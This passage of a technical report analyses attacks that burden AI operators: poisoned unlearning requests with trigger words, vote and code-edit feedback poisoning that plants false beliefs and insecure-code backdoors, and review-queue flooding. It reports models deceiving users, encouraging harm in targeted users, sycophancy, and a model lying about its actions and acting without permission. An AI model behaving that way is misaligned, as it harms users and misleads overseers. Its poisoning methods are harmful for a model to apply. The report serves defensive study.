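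Ren and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) and Mistral (seven billion). They first trained both models on TOFU, then had them unlearn 10% of it, about 400 question-answer pairs. They scored replies by how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in them. With gradient ascent plus a term to protect the retain set, Llama scored 0.160 on prompts containing "please" after the attack, compared with 0.683 after an unmodified request. On prompts without "please", it scored 0.752, slightly better than the 0.702 without an attack. The model had also forgotten the requested material, so a standard test would not have revealed the damage.

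Repairing the model was difficult. The table gives averages over three unlearning methods. A high score is good on prompts containing "please" and bad on the material the model was supposed to forget.

| Situation | Llama, prompts with "please" | Llama, forgotten material | Mistral, prompts with "please" | Mistral, forgotten material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
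| Attack, no defence | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Attack, then further training on clean data | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Attack, after removing unusual examples | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Attack, with added scope term | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Further training restored much of Llama's performance but also brought back some of the forgotten material, so the operator would have to delete it again. On Mistral, further training brought back the forgotten material more than it repaired the damage. Filtering out unusual examples helped only a little, because the rewritten questions look normal.

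Ren and colleagues' own remedy, the scope term, joins a question about forgotten material to an ordinary question during unlearning and trains the model to answer the ordinary one. This fully restored Llama's score on prompts with "please" but recovered slightly less than half of Mistral's loss.

The attack depends on the operator accepting hundreds of examples in the attacker's words. The operator could avoid this by writing the forget set itself from just a name, as *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes. Tests before release could also catch the problem, but only if they included the trigger word, and an attacker could choose a less obvious one than "please".

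### Reasoning models

Attackers can also target models that write out their reasoning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, designed deletion requests that make a model give a wrong answer with plausible reasoning. In one version, the attacker only chooses which genuine training examples to delete. In the other, the attacker also adds a 20-token string to each example.

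The tests used models with between 1.5 billion and eight billion weights. In one task, the model judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and the attacks targeted 20 sentences that it had classified correctly. In one test, a request to delete examples with the added string, covering 5% of the training data, produced three times as many convincing wrong answers as a comparable random request. An attack that chose among genuine examples was less effective, but checking that every example came from the training set would not stop it.

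Another attack damaged the model's reasoning but left its final answers intact, so an operator who checked only the answers would miss the damage. As the share of data deleted rose from 2% to 10%, the measured damage rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 means complete loss of the reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also attacked ordinary language models. On Mistral, a crafted deletion request left the model almost completely unable to answer the targeted questions. Deleting the same amount of randomly chosen data caused a loss of about 38% on those questions, so deletion alone accounted for a substantial part of the damage.

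### Federated unlearning

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each calculates an update from its own records and sends only the update to a central server. If an organisation later asks to delete some records, the server has to rely on what that organisation sends, because the server never received the records themselves.

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banks that share a credit-rating model. One bank wants a rival's customer to get a poor rating. It finds which of its own records most affect the model's prediction for that customer, alters them slightly to resemble the customer's record, and asks the server to unlearn them. Across three datasets, this kind of attack changed the prediction for the target in up to 80% of attempts, with only 0.3% malicious requests.

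The attackers' updates were much larger than other participants' in the early rounds of training, so Chen and colleagues propose that the server shrink unusually large updates. A bank with unusual but genuine records might also send large updates, and shrinking them could leave a valid deletion incomplete.

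## User feedback that forces repairs and rollbacks

If dishonest ratings can damage a model, an attacker might use them to keep the operator busy with repairs. This kind of exhaustion attack could be easier to carry out with ratings than with deletion requests. Rating an answer takes one tap and needs no explanation, whereas a deletion request has to name some data, and the operator can ask for proof of identity before acting on it.

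| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| User feedback enters training | Several companies have documented it |
| A small amount of hostile feedback changes the model | Laboratory tests on small models, with mixed results |
| The operator finds the harm only after release | It has happened, but without an attacker |
| The repair costs more than the feedback did | Plausible, but operators have not published their costs |

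### From a rating to a change in the weights

Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on an answer they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train a model. They first trained a small language model, known as a reward model, on a million answers, some with hearts and some without, to predict the probability that an answer would get one. The main model, with 70 billion weights, then wrote four answers to each prompt. The reward model scored them, and training made the best-scoring answer more likely. On other prompts, separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

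All of the chatbot's users share the same weights, so training on one person's heart can slightly change other people's answers. In a live test, the version trained most strongly on hearts received 28% more of them. Training too strongly on hearts also produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without improving the answers.

Most people never vote, so those who do have more influence. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so someone who leaves 200 hearts adds as many as ordinary users leave on 200,000 messages. Han and colleagues also raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10%. They kept hostile feedback in the data and relied on the safety reward model to limit its effect.

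The company behind the coding tool Cursor works much faster and can update its Composer model as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects users' reactions to the model, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it.

### Planting false claims with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one dishonest user could plant a false claim in a model only by rating its answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. In one test, the false statement described an invented animal called a wag.

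A simplified calculation shows why the choice should be random. Suppose the model gives the false statement with probability p. The attacker can then upvote it in a fraction p of attempts. Each upvote raises the statement's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because training has little left to change once an answer is nearly certain. The average effect per attempt is proportional to

p(1 − p),

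which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. When Hillel and colleagues tried such prompts on GPT-5, it gave the false statement 43% of the time, close to the ideal.

They trained their models directly on the votes, mostly with a method called KTO. For each rated answer, KTO tries to reduce

1 − σ(fβ(r − z)).

Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The logarithm r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and z measures how far the model's answers have drifted overall. β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With β = 1 and z = 0, doubling the probability of an upvoted answer lowers this quantity from 1/2 to 1/3.

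The main tests used Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights, and 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer after training.

| Attacker's aim | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the invented animal | 65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
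| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

The multiple-choice results overstate the danger of false facts, because users normally ask open questions. The false facts did not affect the model's answers to open questions, even after training on 2,000 hostile votes out of 5,000. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, the model repeated the false claim in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and training only had to make it do so more often.

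Ordinary votes did little to weaken the attack. With 100 hostile votes among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of hostile votes matters more than their share. If that holds for larger systems, adding honest users would not protect an operator. The result may depend on the training method, however. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that with another method, the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data.

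The attack was much weaker with DPO, a common method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports similarly limited success for an attack meant to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. When a tenth of the pairs were hostile, it worked 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. The attacks may have been weaker because DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another without making the preferred answer likely in absolute terms.

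Hillel and colleagues also assume in their tests that every hostile vote enters training and that no other reward opposes it. In Meta's system, 200 hostile hearts would be about 0.2% of the 100,000 answers with hearts. The reward model would have to learn to favour the false claim, and the main model would have to include the claim in one of its four answers before training could reinforce it. Nobody has shown that a few hundred votes can do this in a large commercial model.

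### Corrections to code

Code assistants can learn from users' edits as well as their votes. When a programmer corrects a suggestion, the corrected code may become a training example. An attacker can therefore write the text that the model learns from, which makes each edit far more powerful than a vote.

Sun, Du and colleagues (*FDI*, 2024) tested an attack through user feedback on their own version of an open-source assistant with 350 million weights. Nine hostile examples among 85,082 were enough to plant a backdoor. When a programmer's code contained a certain comment, the assistant suggested an outdated and insecure connection protocol in 68.6% of attempts. A second backdoor, which advertised a software library, worked in 20.5% of attempts, and a third, which installed a misspelt, potentially malicious library, worked in 28.7%.

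If every user gives the same amount of feedback, an attacker would need about ten accounts on a service where 100,000 users share their data. At $100 a year each, the accounts would cost $1,000 a year, but some services are free.

Later training on clean feedback can remove a backdoor. In a test that poisoned only the first of five rounds of training, the insecure suggestion appeared in 79.0% of attempts after that round, 31.7% after the second and none after the third. But when hostile examples made up 1% of the first round's data, the suggestion still appeared in 95.8% of attempts after four clean rounds. An attacker can also restore a faded backdoor by repeating the attack.

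Filtering the feedback worked badly. Two of the three detection methods that Sun and colleagues tried would have discarded 35% and 46% of the feedback when nobody was attacking. When 1% of the examples were hostile, only about 1% of the examples the first method flagged were hostile, so it did no better than picking at random.

Repair is simpler if the assistant stores corrections and shows them to the model as examples instead of training on them. Attacks on such a system affected at most 8.8% of test queries, and the operator could undo them by deleting the stored examples.

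### Harm that ordinary tests miss

Training on feedback can also produce harm that affects only a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from personal details and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

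Manual checks could easily miss this too. If the model behaves badly with 2% of users, and only when they discuss one subject that comes up in 1% of conversations, the fault appears in about one conversation in 5,000. A reviewer reading 500 random conversations would have roughly a 90% chance of not seeing it.

Attempts to prevent the harm sometimes made it harder to find. In another simulation, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

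### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

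OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the other results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was therefore in general use for about four days.

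The rollback was fairly quick because OpenAI could return to a good earlier version, although this meant losing any improvements in the update. Preventing a repeat took more work. OpenAI investigated the cause, began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking future launches over behavioural problems even when user trials went well.

Going back to an earlier version doesn't help if the fault has already spread to the next model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this personality, but the habit spread to other responses. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so that model picked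 up the habit too, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress it.

The goblins were harmless, and the reward that caused them did not come from user ratings. But if attackers used ratings to introduce a fault that went unnoticed for as long, the operator might have to repair several models.

### What a repair costs

Companies have not published the cost of these repairs, but Meta's experiment allows a rough estimate. Han and colleagues used 256 high-end graphics processors for one to two days to train each version. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, one such training run would cost about $12,000 to $25,000.

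Suppose an attacker needs 200 upvotes and the model gives the false answer half the time. At 30 seconds each, the 400 attempts would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and cost $50 in labor at $15 an hour. The cost ratio would be roughly 250 to 500. If the attacker also had to buy ten accounts at $100 each, the ratio would fall to between 12 and 23.

This estimate assumes that 200 votes would damage a model like Meta's and that the operator would respond with an extra training run. An operator that updates its model frequently could instead remove the hostile votes before the next scheduled run and pay only for the investigation. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spent a week investigating, that would cost $4,000, or 80 times the attacker's $50. Restoring an earlier version might be even cheaper, but the hostile votes would remain in the data and could damage the next version unless the operator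 found them.

Attackers have targeted feedback channels in practice. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make another spam filter useless. The Gmail spammers wanted their messages delivered, and any repair work for Google was a side effect. There appears to be no public case of someone poisoning feedback to exhaust an operator.

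### Patches and regression tests

Honest reports of faults also create work. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the operator may train the model to refuse it. The patch can be small. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes one only 50 tokens long. On 320 harmful requests, patched models resisted about as well as models given full safety training.

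The operator must then run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the patch has not broken anything else or brought back old problems. If each patch adds one test and the operator runs every accumulated test before releasing each patch, n patches require n(n + 1)/2 test runs, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of patches. A hundred patches require 5,050 test runs, and a thousand require 500,500.

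Whether repeated testing is a burden depends on the cost of each run. If a report costs its sender $5 and a person spends $2 worth of time checking each test result, testing alone costs the operator about 20 times what the reports cost the attacker after 100 patches, and 200 times after 1,000. If a program checks the results for one cent each, testing costs a tenth as much as the reports after 100 patches and the same amount after 1,000. Releasing patches in groups of ten would cut the test runs for 100 patches from 5,050 to 550. The attacker must also find real faults, since a false report takes up a reviewer's time but should not lead to a patch.

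Patches that teach a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. If each patch blocked a different 0.1% of the harmless requests the model had previously answered, 100 patches would block about 10% of them. No large developer appears to have published the actual percentage per patch, or what its regression tests cost per patch.

*ORFuzz* (2025) presents 1,855 harmless requests that ten language models refused 63.56% of the time on average. Ordinary users would be refused far less often, because the program that generated these requests searched for ones that models would wrongly refuse. Still, there are many wrongful refusals for an attacker to report. Fixing them might weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, so the operator would have to test those refusals again.

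User ratings add to this problem because people rarely reward a refusal. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and that filtering the training data barely helped. A round of feedback training could therefore undo an earlier safety patch even without an attacker, so the operator needs to repeat its safety tests after each round. At Cursor's fastest pace of one release every five hours, the operator would have to run those tests about 34 times a week.

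When a regression test fails, the operator may have to cancel a release, which can cost much more than the test. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Pearl does not link these faults to user feedback. OpenAI found them before release, unlike the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

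## Review queues and the capacity of overseers

Before an operator patches a model or deletes anything in response to a request, a reviewer has to decide whether the request is justified. Reviewers spend time even on requests they reject, so false requests can use up their time without changing the model.

### Why false requests are slow to judge

The sender of a false request only has to make it plausible, but the reviewer has to find out whether it is true. Suppose someone spends five minutes writing a complaint that a chatbot "sometimes" reveals their home address. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a reviewer who tries the prompt once and sees no address has learned little. If the model revealed the address in 1% of its answers, 20 attempts would still miss it 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The reviewer would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, and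 about 3,000 if the rate were 0.1%. A program can run the attempts, but the sender can still reply that the reviewer used the wrong wording.

AI has made plausible reports much cheaper to produce. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible flaws. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. Each possible flaw therefore cost about nine cents to report and would cost $36 to check, about 400 times as much. The example comes from a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, and it assumes that an engineer looks at every possible flaw.

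### How delays grow near full capacity

Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive each day and μ the average number that a team can judge. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time between a request's arrival and the decision is

1/(μ − λ).

The table applies this to a team that can judge 100 cases a day. The last column gives the average number of cases waiting or under review, which is λ times the average time.

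| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | Grows without limit | Grows by about 10 a day |

If 80 honest requests arrive each day, an attacker who adds 19 false ones makes everyone wait 20 times as long. At the earlier invented prices of $5 to write a request and $20 to review it, the attacker spends $95 a day and the operator spends $380. The operator spends only 4 times as much as the attacker, and this ratio would be the same if the team were half idle. The ratio leaves out the delay to honest requests, which depends on how close the team already is to its limit.

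The formula holds under fairly strict assumptions. Requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. The time needed to judge a case follows an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. The team works on one case at a time in order of arrival, and nobody withdraws a request. The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue with 99 arrivals a day would take on the order of a year to reach. A team whose members work on separate cases needs a slightly different formula, but its delays also rise steeply near capacity.

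An attacker can break these assumptions. If 1,000 false requests arrived in one morning, an honest request sent just afterwards would wait ten days. With 80 honest requests still arriving daily, the team could reduce the backlog by only 20 cases a day, so clearing it would take 50 days.

Difficult requests use up reviewers' spare capacity faster. If a false request takes ten times as long to judge as an ordinary one, two a day use it all up.

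Curl's maintainers have described the same problem from experience. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that if the team didn't handle security reports about as fast as they arrived, "the backlog just grows".

### Mistaken takedown notices

Online takedown systems have dealt with doubtful requests for more than two decades. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send a search engine or website host a short notice asking it to remove material. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen senders and recipients of these notices. The recipients used most of their reviewing capacity on a small number of hard cases, such as whether someone had a right to reuse part of a work. At one large company, as many as 15 people might examine a difficult notice. Staff at another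 would make "six passes" looking for the material, and 7% to 8% of the requests it received were for material that was not on its servers.

The researchers also checked by hand a random sample of notices from a set of 108 million requests sent over six months in 2013, mostly to Google's web search. Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity, though a questionable request can still turn out to be valid. In one request out of 25, the material didn't match the work the sender claimed to be protecting, which would mean about 4.5 million such mistakes in the whole set. Google helped fund the work but had no say in its methods or results.

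All of those notices appeared to come from automated systems, but people also sent bad ones. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions. One person sent 53% of them, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid.

The volume is now far larger. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, copyright owners reported more than five billion web addresses to Google Search in 2025, or about 14 million a day. If a person spent one minute on each, Google would need about 29,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, so it almost certainly leaves most of the decisions to software. Google removed about 54% of the addresses and took no action on 3%, while 8% were duplicates. The remaining 35% were not in its index, and Google blocked them in advance; reports of this kind resemble requests to delete data that a model never learned.

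Bing accepted removal requests for 99.71% of the 254.7 million addresses reported in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. The figure leaves out notices that failed a preliminary check. Neither company's numbers are error rates, because an accepted false notice counts as a success. Urban and colleagues found that four services removed everything they were asked to, and most others removed material when in doubt because leaving it up could expose them to a lawsuit.

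### A fraudulent campaign against Google

Nearly every recipient that Urban and colleagues interviewed had seen people deliberately misuse notices, for instance to harass competitors or silence critics. The best-documented campaign led to a lawsuit in November 2023, when Google accused two men in Vietnam of sending fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. According to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024), the men used at least 65 Google accounts and wanted to remove competitors who sold similar T-shirts.

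Lex Lumina, the law firm that represented Google, said the campaign cost millions of dollars and took thousands of hours of employees' time. If the total was 3,000 hours, that is about a minute and a half per address. The damage came from the number of notices, since each took little time to handle.

The defendants never responded, and Google asked the court to order them to stop but did not ask for money, as TorrentFreak reported in *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The court ruled for Google on 27 September 2024 in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, barring the men from sending false notices or opening new Google accounts. Because nobody contested the case, the court never tested Google's account of the costs at a trial.

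The men wanted the pages removed, and light review helped them. Closer review would have prevented more of the removals but taken more time, so a company that tries to limit its reviewers' workload can end up granting false requests. An AI operator that grants such requests could add unnecessary filters or, if it uses unlearning, damage the model in the way described earlier.

### AI-written reports to curl

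Curl received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). About 20% were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text, and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. In one week it received eight reports. Some members of the seven-person security team had only about three hours a week for curl.

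In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real, so the team read about seven reports for each vulnerability it found. When that share fell to 5%, it had to read 20, which would take 30 to 240 hours at the same pace.

The team first tried to discourage bad reports. From May 2025, reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, and the team banned anyone who sent slop. According to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, people admitted to using AI in only three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better but didn't stop the reports.

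At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports. Its reward programme had paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. The team also moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, but found GitHub's tools inadequate and returned to HackerOne in March without the rewards.

The slop then almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept rising. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg put the rate at about double that of 2025, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. It is hard to tell how much ending the rewards contributed to the drop in slop, because AI tools were improving at the same time. Stenberg suspected that money had attracted the slop, but Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and had seen no meaningful increase over the previous year.

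Better reports did not reduce the work. A reviewer can close a false report after disproving it, but a true one also needs a fix and a public explanation. In his October talk, Stenberg said each report takes hours to days, and higher-quality ones take longer. Many describe real but trivial faults. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports of behaviour that was not a fault, and one report that was completely wrong. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

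By then the team had changed how it worked. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and its members used the month to rest and review other people's code. Stenberg found almost no drawbacks, though he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October, curl has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers more time to exploit a known flaw. Stenberg acknowledges that it does not reduce the work per report, but it may spread that work over more people.

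### Other open-source projects

Not every project has recovered from slop as curl has. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026, because automated submissions were increasing and the vast majority were invalid. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google has promised an update in early 2027. Popular projects used to get two or three reports a week each, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), but by March 2026 some were getting hundreds at once.

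Proposed changes to code create a similar burden. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, respondents estimated that about a quarter of these changes were low quality or AI-generated. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that the share was close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors, whose maintainers now worry most about burnout. The survey question combined low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, so some of that quarter may be good code.

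### How far reports about AI models are similar

AI operators also receive reports that take more work to check than to write, and they can't safely ignore them. Small but real faults are probably easier to find in a chatbot than in curl, because a chatbot accepts any text and nobody has specified the right answer to most of it. A sender could therefore submit many valid but minor complaints, as the scanner did for curl.

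Reports about a chatbot may be harder to check than reports about ordinary software. A good report to curl includes a short program that triggers the flaw, so the team can run it and see the flaw for themselves. A report about a chatbot may describe behavior that appears in one of a thousand answers, and reviewers may disagree about whether that answer was harmful.

Large AI companies have advantages over curl because they can hire reviewers and, for privacy requests, insist on proof of identity. OpenAI reported an average of about 2,050 deletion requests a day for 2024, but most were probably routine, so the figure is little evidence of how fast the company could judge disputed ones. Unlike curl, a company that must answer privacy requests within a month can't stop accepting them for July.

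No large AI developer appears to have published how many reports of faulty model behaviour it receives or how long it takes to judge one. The open-source record shows that easily produced reports can overwhelm a small team, but applying this to a well-funded company requires guessing about its staffing. The record also includes no clear case of someone trying to exhaust the reviewers. Most people who sent reports to curl seem to have wanted money or believed they were helping.

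### Using AI to review requests

Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI tools to help check submissions. People who use AI said it cut their review time by more than 40%, but the saving shrank as the work got harder. On the most complex tasks, about one in five developers said AI slowed them down.

A 40% saving would raise the capacity of the team in the table from 100 to about 167 cases a day. If AI also doubled arrivals from 80 to 160 a day, the average time to a decision would be 1/(167 − 160), or about 0.15 days, three times what it was before either side used AI. By May 2026, curl's reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, a larger increase than the doubling assumed here.

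AI can save more time by removing weak reports before a person sees them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The companies did this checking before sending the reports. An attacker has no reason to do the same, so an operator would have to pay for its own screening.

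Contrast Security's figures give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an AI check costs ten cents and refers one report in ten to an engineer, who spends $36 on it. The average cost per report falls from $36 to $3.70, and the ratio from about 400 to about 40. Referrals account for nearly all of the remaining cost, so if the sender wrote reports ambiguous enough that the AI referred half of them, the average would rise to $18.10 and the ratio to about 200. The check itself may also become more expensive, since Zhou, Wang and colleagues found in *From Shield to Target* (2026) that attackers can make AI monitors slow and expensive to run.

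Screening also makes mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are valid, and the AI rejects 90% of the false requests but also 10% of the valid ones. Reviewers then see 140 requests instead of 1,000, and five people with valid requests are wrongly refused. The operator could protect them by letting anyone appeal to a human reviewer, but an attacker could then appeal all 855 rejected false requests and put nearly all the work back in the queue.

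## Secret randomness and guaranteed running times as defences

Programmers have two established ways to keep an attacker from triggering an algorithm's worst case. They can use a secret random choice to determine which inputs are slow, so that outsiders cannot prepare one, or they can use an algorithm that is reasonably fast on every input. Unlearning systems can use both, but neither works as well for deleting data as for hash tables.

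### Keyed hash functions

Hash flooding works because the attacker can predict which strings will share a bucket. A keyed hash function mixes a secret random number, the seed, into every calculation. Strings that share a bucket under one seed are spread across different buckets under another, so the attacker can't prepare a set of colliding strings in advance.

Universal hashing turns this idea into a guarantee. A family of hash functions is universal if, for any two different strings, a randomly drawn member of the family puts them in the same bucket with probability of at most about 1/b, where b is the number of buckets. The attacker may choose the strings but not the function. Since n strings form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the expected number of comparisons is at most about

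n(n − 1)/(2b).

For 10,000 strings and 10,000 buckets, this is about 5,000, the same as for random strings. Colliding strings would need 50 million.

The protection slows hashing somewhat. Crosby and Wallach measured 33 megabytes a second for a universal hash function and 50 for the simplest unprotected one on data fetched from main memory. The gap was wider when the data was already in the processor's cache.

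### How weak seeds and leaks undo the protection

Crosby and Wallach recommended a function that multiplies each part of a string by its own secret number and adds the results:

H(m) = m₀k₀ + m₁k₁ + …

Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, explain how a timing leak can defeat a linear hash function that relies on secret randomness. Looking up a string in a hash table takes slightly longer if another string is already in its bucket. By timing many lookups, an attacker can find two strings that collide, and because the function is linear, one collision leads to many more.

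Suppose there are eight buckets and the secret numbers are 3 and 5. The strings (1, 2) and (4, 5) hash to 13 and 37. Both leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so both strings go into bucket 5. The strings differ by (3, 3). Adding that difference to (4, 5) gives (7, 8), which hashes to 61 and also goes into bucket 5, as does every further string in the series. The attacker can produce them all without knowing the secret numbers.

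A long seed does not help if the function using it is weak. In April 2012, Python's developers added an option to mix a 128-bit seed into the language's hash function. Aumasson and Bernstein recovered the seed from two hash values. Fedor Indutny later used timing differences to attack the seed in V8, the JavaScript engine behind Node.js. According to Changelog's *HashWick V8 vulnerability*, the first version of his attack worked only from the same machine, and he described the results of a later attempt as "murky".

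Aumasson and Bernstein instead propose SipHash, which is designed so that even an attacker who sees the bucket of every string they try cannot predict the bucket of the next one. SipHash takes 141 processor cycles to hash a 16-byte string, compared with 82 and 126 for two fast functions without this protection.

The attacker can still try strings at random and keep those that collide. If the table has about n buckets, each collision takes about n attempts, so collecting n colliding strings takes about n². With 1,000 buckets, a million attempts would yield about 1,000 colliding strings, which would cause about 500,000 comparisons. If the attacker could predict the hash function, all million strings could collide and cause 500 billion comparisons.

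Engineers sometimes settle for less protection to keep another feature. V8 stored number-like strings under their numeric value, which caused the flaw of March 2026 described earlier. Schaumann (2026) relays in *NodeJS Security Releases fixes High, 5 Medium, 2 Low severity issues* that the usual trigger was a server reading JSON, a common format for exchanging data. The repair had to let V8 recover the number from its hash quickly. The new hash function aims for weaker protection than SipHash does. Cheung (2026) describes it in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* as unpredictable enough to stop a "blind" attacker, presumably one who can't observe the hash values.

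### Hiding which data is expensive to delete

Quantized Sufficient Statistics (QSS), the Meta system described earlier, is the unlearning design closest to a keyed hash function. It deletes most examples by subtracting them from stored totals. A small random fraction ρ of the data trains the base model, and only deleting an example in that fraction forces a rebuild.

When the system promises to delete whole examples, the bins that hold the totals also depend on the random fraction, so the rebuild has to be complete. When Tavory and colleagues removed 100 of 162,770 face photographs and refitted the bins, the bin assignments of all the remaining photographs changed.

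The membership of the random fraction is secret, like a hash seed. An attacker who knew which examples were in it could ask to delete only those and force a rebuild every time. Without that knowledge, the attacker would need 200 requests per rebuild on average when ρ is 0.5%.

Tavory and colleagues propose keeping several copies of the system, each with its own random fraction, so that the others can serve users while the operator rebuilds one. With three copies, the chance that a deletion hits at least one of them is

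1 − (1 − 0.005)³ ≈ 1.49%.

An operator who starts a rebuild after every hit and finishes it before the next will rebuild once per 67 deletions, or about 150 times per 10,000. A single copy would need only 50 rebuilds, so the extra copies keep the service running but triple the number of rebuilds.

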